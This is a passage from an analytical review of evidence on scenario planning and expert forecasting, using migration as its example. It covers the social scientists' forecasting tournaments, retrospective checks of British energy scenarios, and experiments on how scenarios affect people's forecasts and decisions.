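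If the evaluators can agree on a scenario, they can also score the likelihoods that the experts gave. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the result (1 for the scenario that happened, 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the squares:

$$B=\sum_{i=1}^{4}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Someone who gives every scenario 25 per cent always scores 0.75, and lower scores are better. The experts' average likelihoods would score 0.69 if the scenario they thought most likely happened and 0.88 if the least likely one did. Being right would improve their score only slightly, because their likelihoods were close to an even split.

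### Social scientists against simple benchmarks

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) ran a much larger test of expert forecasts in two tournaments during the Covid-19 pandemic and published the results in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, was the corresponding author.

The teams forecast up to 12 monthly series about the United States, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each of the two main parties, political polarisation, and several measures of racial and gender bias. The organisers gave every team the same data, starting in January 2017. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the twelve months from May 2020. Six months later, the organisers invited those teams to update their forecasts and let new teams join, and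 120 teams forecast the remaining six months.

The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the American public, who had seen the same data, and with three forecasts that need no expertise: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data.

In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three simple forecasts on only one of the 12 series, explicit bias about gender and careers. They did clearly better than the public on four, including life satisfaction and polarisation. In the second tournament, they beat all three simple forecasts on five series, most of them measures of racial bias, but their polarisation forecasts were less accurate than the straight-line forecast.

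The average MASE in the first tournament ranged from about 1 for the easiest series to nearly 6 for the hardest. A MASE above 1 sounds like a failure, but it is a harsh standard here. The bottom of the fraction measures changes over a single month, while the forecasts reached a year ahead. The errors of a random walk grow with the square root of the horizon, so even the best possible forecaster of a true random walk would average

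$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt{12}\right)\approx 2.4$$

over the next twelve months. The past data also came from a calm period, and the forecasts from a turbulent one. The comparison with simple forecasts is fairer, because they faced the same year.

#### What the better teams did

About two-fifths of the forecasts in each tournament relied on theory or intuition alone. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate, and in the first tournament, forecasts that didn't use past data were no better than the public's. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if they included people from several disciplines, someone who had published research on the topic, or someone who had entered forecasting tournaments before.

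These advantages were small. The teams' strategies and characteristics together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the series explained far more. New information had a clearer effect. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average MASE for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had data from the start of the pandemic. Teams that updated an old forecast did no better than teams that had just joined.

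Experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. This is a concern for methods like the one Abel and colleagues used, which gave more confident experts narrower distributions. If confident experts are no more accurate, narrowing their distributions makes a forecast look more certain without improving it.

The study has limits as evidence about migration workshops because its longest horizon was a year, its teams chose which series to forecast, and one extraordinary event affected the whole period. Grossmann told PsyPost (2023) that psychological scientists had shown similar shortcomings in predicting societal change in a companion study, so the problem was not confined to one tournament. Migration specialists might do better on a subject with steadier causes, such as family reunion.

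Workshop participants usually reason from experience and theory, and forecasters who took this approach in the first tournament did no better than the public. If a workshop ends by asking for numerical estimates, the organisers should first give participants past data and a simple forecast, then check whether participants' changes improve the forecast.

### British energy scenarios after twenty years

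Energy researchers have been writing scenarios for longer than migration researchers, so they can look back further. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research organisation, published a set of scenarios in 2005. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) compares these and more than 80 others from 2002 to 2009 with what happened by 2022.

| | 2002 | 2022 | What the scenarios had for 2022 |
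|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy demand, in million tonnes of oil equivalent | 147 | 116 | One scenario close to 116, most well above it |
| Renewable energy | Small share of electricity | More than ten times as much | Less growth in most scenarios |
| Power stations that capture and store carbon | None | None | Operating at scale in most scenarios |
| Electricity's share of household energy | 22% | 24% | At least 55% in Tyndall's own scenarios |
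| Electricity's share of transport energy | – | 2% | More in every scenario with data |

Only Tyndall's own "Red" scenario came close to actual demand. Many others had demand falling, but by much less. None had coal, with or without carbon capture, disappearing from Britain by 2022. This test is slightly unfair, because Britain's last coal-fired power station closed only in 2024, but coal had almost disappeared by 2022, whereas it played a large part in many scenarios.

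Most of the scenarios described 2050, so the team estimated their energy demand in 2022 by drawing a straight line from the starting year to 2050. That affects which ones look accurate. A scenario that started at 147 in 2002 had to fall to about 73 by 2050, roughly half, to reach 116 in 2022 on such a line. Suppose another scenario had demand fall to 116 by 2022 and stay there. The straight line would give

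$$147-(147-116)\times\frac{20}{48}\approx 134$$

for 2022, and the scenario would count as a miss even though its writers had described exactly what happened. The method can also make a scenario look right when its savings come mostly in the 2040s. The broad finding probably survives, since some scenarios had demand above its 2002 level, but the claim that only one came close is less secure.

Red got nearly the right number, but it may have had only part of the explanation, as in the invented example. Its writers concentrated on reducing demand, and greater efficiency did play a key role. However, the team also lists weaker economic growth than expected, factories moving abroad and Covid-19 among the causes, and none of the scenarios treated a much smaller economy as a way to use less energy.

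#### Why so many scenarios missed in the same direction

In February 2026 the Tyndall researchers discussed these results with ten experts on energy and climate. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the discussion that the gap was "not primarily a story about poor foresight". Government departments had commissioned many of the early studies and influenced their assumptions. Several of the models searched for the cheapest mix of technologies, a method better suited to gradual change than to a sudden fall in the cost of wind power.

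The researchers argue that ordinary uncertainty would have produced errors in both directions for every kind of technology. Instead, the scenarios overestimated carbon capture, which would have let Britain keep burning fossil fuels, and underestimated renewables and reductions in demand. Bias is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit everything in the review. The scenarios also overestimated electric transport, and about half of those with data had transport using less energy than it did, which would have required big changes to how people travel.

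The experts disagreed about whether the optimism over carbon capture had been unreasonable. One pointed out that oil companies had used its main components for years. The same person was "absolutely certain" that modellers were now repeating the mistake with technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. All ten experts already knew the outcome, which makes it easy to find reasons for it, and several had helped to shape the field they were judging.

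*Energy scenario choices*, an earlier review by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, gives some independent support. They also compared British energy scenarios with the country's actual transition and found that the choice of scenarios reflected the debates of the time. They recommend using several organisations and methods, and paying more attention to changes in how governments run the energy system than to exact model values.

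Neither review tested whether a simple model would have done better. A 2002 forecast of no change in demand would have been 31 million tonnes too high in 2022, but still closer than every scenario in which demand rose. A time-series model with a prediction interval would have been a more useful comparison, because it could show whether the actual figure of 116 million tonnes also fell outside the range expected from past data.

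### What would count as failure

Many scenario writers would object to these checks because scenarios are not meant to predict. Gharde and colleagues describe scenarios as ways to explore what is possible. In a 2020 presentation, Acostamadiedo and colleagues argued that people should judge scenarios and expert opinion by whether they inform policy discussions, help people understand how complex migration is and challenge their assumptions.

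The objection holds for any single scenario, since at most one quadrant of a matrix can come true, and even that one will not happen as written. But if no event could count against a set of scenarios, a government would have no reason to pay for a careful set over a careless one. Scenarios meant for exploring can still fail in several ways.

The relative certainties, meaning the trends that appear in all four scenarios, are forecasts even if the writers never call them that, and they can turn out to be wrong. Organisers could ask participants for a probability for each one, such as the economic growth in Africa that the African group at PACES expected, and score the answers later. Shell's planners would have scored well in 1973, because they treated a disruption in oil supplies as certain.

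A set of scenarios can also be too narrow. If the outcome falls outside all of them, they have not helped readers prepare for it. This is the most serious criticism of the British energy scenarios, because their writers explicitly tried to explore a wide range, yet nearly all of them left out the level of demand that occurred.

Leaving out a cause is a worse failure if people could have known about it. It would be harsh to blame a workshop in 2010 for omitting a particular virus. But one expert at the Tyndall workshop said that a European directive on pollution from large power stations had significantly influenced the decline of coal. The EU adopted that directive in 2001, before any of the scenarios reviewed were published, so the writers could have considered what it might do.

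The hardest part is judging whether a set of scenarios included the right cause, because people who know what happened can read almost anything into a vague story. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing a dated list of the causes in each scenario, with early signs of each. Years later, judges who do not know which workshop wrote which list could compare the lists with events. They should also count the causes each workshop listed, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one.

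These tests also need a simple benchmark, like the random walk for forecasts. An obvious one is to take the two most common developments in the review of migration scenarios, international cooperation and economic growth, and combine high and low levels of each into four short scenarios. Anyone could write these in an afternoon. A workshop that takes 25 people away from their jobs for two and a half days should identify causes that these four scenarios leave out, and some of those causes should turn out to matter.

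## What scenarios do to people's forecasts and decisions

Arie de Geus, who once led planning at Shell, argued in 1988 that the point of planning was to change people's minds, not to produce plans. If he was right, scenarios can miss what happens and still be useful, as long as the people who used them think better afterwards. Researchers can test whether scenarios improve thinking with experiments, ask participants what they learned, or look for decisions that changed. Participants usually report much larger benefits than experiments find, and well-documented changes in decisions are rare.

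### Whether scenarios widen people's ranges

Most people are overconfident when they estimate uncertain quantities. According to *Unpacking the Future*, ranges that people expect to be right 90 per cent of the time typically contain the outcome only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. If thinking about several futures made people widen their ranges, their forecasts would reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

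Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, ran two experiments on how scenarios affect people's forecasts. MBA students chose quantities such as a profit margin or a market share and gave a forecast with a range around it. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have done so simply because he asked twice. They may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answers were too confident.

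Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group, and found the opposite. They asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about the quantities they were forecasting.

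An organisation that only wants wider ranges may not need scenarios, because *Unpacking the Future* also describes a simple way of asking for estimates that widens the ranges.

### Forecasting demand with and without scenarios

Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, gave people past figures and a model's forecast, along with an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic scenario, both or neither. Participants gave a single forecast, a best case, a worst case and the chance of a surprise. They worked alone, then agreed on forecasts in groups. Scenarios made people more confident in their ranges. Other research by the same group suggests that people adjust a model's forecast less when it comes with scenarios, which helps if the model is good.

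Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave participants no model forecast and measured accuracy directly. They showed 68 business students taking a forecasting course at a Turkish university charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for week 21 was always 125. The students forecast demand, estimated the chance that it would be within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce, up to the factory's total capacity of 750.

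One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic paragraph about each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the optimistic paragraph described good reviews that might raise demand slightly, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier that might reduce it.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from production decisions (units) |
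|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Scenarios made the students' forecast errors about 40 per cent larger. Forecasting software that used only the past figures had an average error of 10.7, lower than any of the three groups. The students' production decisions were also worse with scenarios, mainly because their forecasts were less accurate.

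Scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, the students' answers implied they were roughly 70 to 80 per cent sure that demand would be within 5 per cent of their forecast. Even a forecast of exactly 125 had a 38 per cent chance of being that close for the steadier products and a 20 per cent chance for the more volatile ones.

Students in all the groups relied too much on the latest week, and scenarios made this worse. Suppose demand for a steady product averages 125 but reached 145 last week. According to Goodwin and colleagues' regression, students would forecast about 144 without scenarios and about 156 with them. The researchers think that a high final week made the optimistic scenario seem convincing, so students paid less attention to the pessimistic one. If so, someone who reads a "borders open" scenario and a "borders close" scenario after a year of record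 immigration may mostly remember the first.

The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of scenarios. Students read that demand might change, but the researchers scored every forecast against 125, as if demand could not change. A student who took the supplier dispute seriously had a good reason to forecast lower demand. Still, the two stories implied opposite changes, so a careful reader might have stayed near the average.

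The experiment is also a poor imitation of a workshop, because the students read two short paragraphs that somebody else had written. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, compare the two methods and find little evidence that scenarios reduce biases in forecasting. They suggest this could be because the scenarios were short and the forecasters had no part in writing them. That is plausible, but it would mean that researchers have done the least testing on the kind of scenario exercise most likely to work.

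Showing people opposite scenarios side by side can distort their estimates in another way. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index if a particular scenario came true. Participants who had read both the best and worst cases made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, than those who had read only one. Reading the worst case should not change a forecast for the best case, because the two describe different futures.

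This could affect any workshop that assigns numbers to the four quadrants of a matrix. In the IOM and NIDI survey, some of the difference between the four scenarios may have come from experts comparing them. Organisers could check for this by giving some experts only one scenario each.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario becomes more convincing as its writers add causes and details, but each detail makes it less probable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a government will create a new visa for care workers within five years. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that immigration will rise by at least a fifth. If it does not, the chance is 20 per cent. The probability of the story in which the visa arrives and immigration rises is

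$$P(\text{visa and rise}) = 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$$

But immigration can also rise without the visa, so the total probability of a rise is

$$P(\text{rise}) = 0.18 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.32$$

The visa story cannot be more likely than the rise alone, because it is one of the ways the rise can happen. If the writers add that most of the new workers settle in small towns, and there is an even chance of that, the probability of the whole story falls to 9 per cent.

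Many people judge this the wrong way round because the visa gives them a reason to expect the rise. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in 1983. At a conference in 1982, they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that a Soviet invasion of Poland would occur that year, followed by the same suspension of relations. The second group's probability estimates were roughly three times as high.

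A detailed story can also correct a mistake. An official who had never thought of a care visa might have put the chance of a rise at 20 per cent, and should raise it to 32 per cent after reading the story. But the official would be wrong to give the story itself more than an 18 per cent chance. Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works because people find detailed stories too believable, which offsets their tendency to consider too few futures. The two biases may differ in size, though, and nobody in a workshop can tell whether they have cancelled out.

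In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect experts' probability estimates. He asked specialists to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, and to imagine in detail how each could come about. They then judged many of the futures more likely, and their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent, which is impossible for mutually exclusive futures.

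The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily question their own. They were the better forecasters in the rest of his research. The Oxford migration project looked for similar people when it chose participants who could doubt their own views. A workshop of such people may be good at imagining futures but bad at judging how likely they are. Requiring likelihoods to add up to 100 per cent, as the IOM and NIDI survey did, prevents impossible totals, but people can still be too confident in the most vivid future.

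Later research that Tetlock co-wrote found that training in scenarios can improve forecasts. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, describe two experiments, published in 2014 and 2016, in which trained people forecast geopolitical events more accurately. The training taught them to consider more possible futures, look for causes, make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent and avoid predicting too much change. The improvement may have come from the lessons on probability as much as from the scenarios. Tetlock has since argued for combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasting. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied to several critics who doubted that anyone can put useful probabilities on very uncertain futures in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*

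Wicke and colleagues also checked how often the statements inside scenarios came true. In December 2015 they asked 40 Turkish students to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the following six months. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later. The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, an average of 4.4 each, although they had not been asked for any. Forty-four per cent of these forecasts came true.

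The researchers call this a reasonable way to make forecasts, but they had no simple benchmark, and most of the statements were vague. The researchers rated almost every scenario as coherent, yet more than half of the forecasts were wrong. If a scenario contained four independent forecasts with a 44 per cent chance each, the chance that all four came true would be

$$0.44^4 \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 per cent. The real chance would be higher if the events tended to happen together, but a reader should not expect a coherent scenario to come true as a whole.

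### Whether scenarios lead to different choices

Scenarios can improve a decision without improving a forecast, for example by leading a housing ministry to choose a plan that works for both 60,000 and 200,000 immigrants. Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect decisions in three workshops on investment in American roads, railways and ports. Experts such as transport executives and government planners first judged real proposals over a 30-year horizon without seeing any scenario. Each then worked with a single scenario, and they judged the proposals again after discussing all the scenarios.

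In a scenario workshop at a state transport department, experts changed 55 per cent of their judgements, and support for the proposals fell from 80 to 73 per cent. In another at a port, experts changed 69 per cent of their judgements, but their average confidence was 81 per cent both before and after.

Working with one scenario generally moved experts towards proposals that suited it. At the port, when a group had found a proposal useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of changed judgements overall. The comparison is a little circular because the same experts had just voted on which proposals were useful. But it suggests that an official who reads only one of several scenarios may form a one-sided view.

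At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how flexibly to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The table shows the percentage of their choices that went to each option.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: commit to specific projects | 65 | 50 |
| Second | 15 | 15 |
| Third | 12 | 23 |
| Most flexible: set money aside for that kind of infrastructure | 7 | 11 |

The shift is fairly large, but none of the workshops had a control group. The facilitators had led a discussion of which investments worked in most scenarios, and the experts read in the questionnaire that the options differed in flexibility, so they may have guessed which answers the organisers preferred.

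*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* provides better evidence because it compares scenarios with forecasts. Participants used software to explore ways of managing a fishery. Those given scenarios explored the options in a similar way to those given forecasts, but more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seemed to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

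Scenarios do affect decisions, but not always for the better. A housing ministry that prepares for both 60,000 and 200,000 immigrants may pay for flexibility it never uses. Whether that flexibility is worth the money depends on how likely the extremes are.

Other experiments also found benefits. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the participants rated this quality themselves. In a laboratory game described in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, analysing several scenarios strengthened players' belief in a new strategy, which helped them abandon one that had stopped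 working. This may be the most relevant result for governments, which often keep a migration policy long after conditions have changed.

### What participants say they learned

After the Oxford project on global migration ended, various participants told the researchers that it had helped their work. Vezzoli and colleagues report that these participants valued meeting people from other sectors, came to understand better what drives migration, and liked the exercises that challenged their views. The researchers do not say how many participants reported this, and people who found the workshops a waste of time had less reason to get in touch.

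Some of the learning probably had little to do with scenarios. Charts of North African birth rates surprised many participants, but a short presentation could have shown the same charts at much lower cost. The discussion may still have helped people see what the figures could mean for migration.

The information given to participants can also mislead them. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. When researchers first showed participants real but one-sided views of the business environment, they could see the future very differently and write different scenarios. So a participant who says a workshop changed their view of migration may have learned something true or absorbed the organisers' opinions.

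CAST's *Public visions of Wales in 2035* (2026) gives figures for similar self-reports. In February 2026, the climate research centre CAST and the Welsh Government held two three-hour workshops with 31 residents. The participants discussed a vision of a low-carbon Wales that the organisers had written, invented characters who lived in it, and wrote postcards from 2035. Afterwards, 72 per cent believed they would think more about climate issues. More than half said they would talk to others about the workshop and take part in more government initiatives.

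Some participants probably did not answer, because no whole number of people out of 31 gives 72 per cent. More importantly, those who did were predicting their own behaviour just after a friendly event at which officials had listened to them. They may have meant what they said but forgotten the workshop by the summer. CAST uses the responses to recommend more events like these, but it had no comparison group and does not report a later check on what people did. Unlike scenario workshops, these used one desirable future, which some participants called a "utopia", instead of several possible ones.

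People can also be wrong about whether scenarios helped them. In the demand experiment, students who had received scenarios rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5, although their errors were about 40 per cent larger than those of students without scenarios. They could not see how well they would have forecast without the scenarios. Organisers could learn more by putting the same factual questions to participants, and to similar people who did not attend, before the workshop and six months later.

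### Decisions that changed

The best-known business cases rely mainly on what managers say influenced them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios, one of which, about a deregulated global market, convinced them to invest in retail shops. The article calls such examples anecdotal. UPS might have bought the shops anyway, and companies rarely publicise the scenarios that led them to a bad investment.

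A study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, the agency's base for human spaceflight, is more detailed. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. One of the study's researchers had worked at NASA for more than 30 years. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which assumed that the centre would remain dominant. Many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic.

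The leaders nevertheless began to adopt the idea of linking NASA with outside partners. The centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, so the scenario had pointed in a useful direction. It is less clear whether the scenario caused the change. NASA as a whole started paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, and the centre would have had to respond to that even without a scenario. An insider may also know details that outsiders miss, and may overestimate the scenario's influence.

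Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they built or used their scenarios. Only some showed concrete changes in their investments, business models or risk management. Public reports may leave out some internal decisions, but companies with a good example of such a change would have a reason to mention it. Many seem to have treated scenario analysis as a disclosure requirement.

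Profits are an even less reliable guide to the effects of scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study that linked it with faster growth and higher profitability, but point out that successful companies may simply be more likely to do it.

For migration, Vezzoli and colleagues describe benefits to participants but don't describe any resulting policy changes, and they warn against treating scenarios as a prescription for policy. A government could look for an effect on policy by writing down its plans and reasons before a workshop, then comparing them with what it does a year later. If a housing ministry had planned only for 150,000 immigrants and afterwards bought land that it could use if 250,000 came or sell if only 80,000 did, the comparison would show a change. Interviews and minutes could then help establish whether the workshop caused the change or whether the latest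 immigration figures would have led to the same decision.
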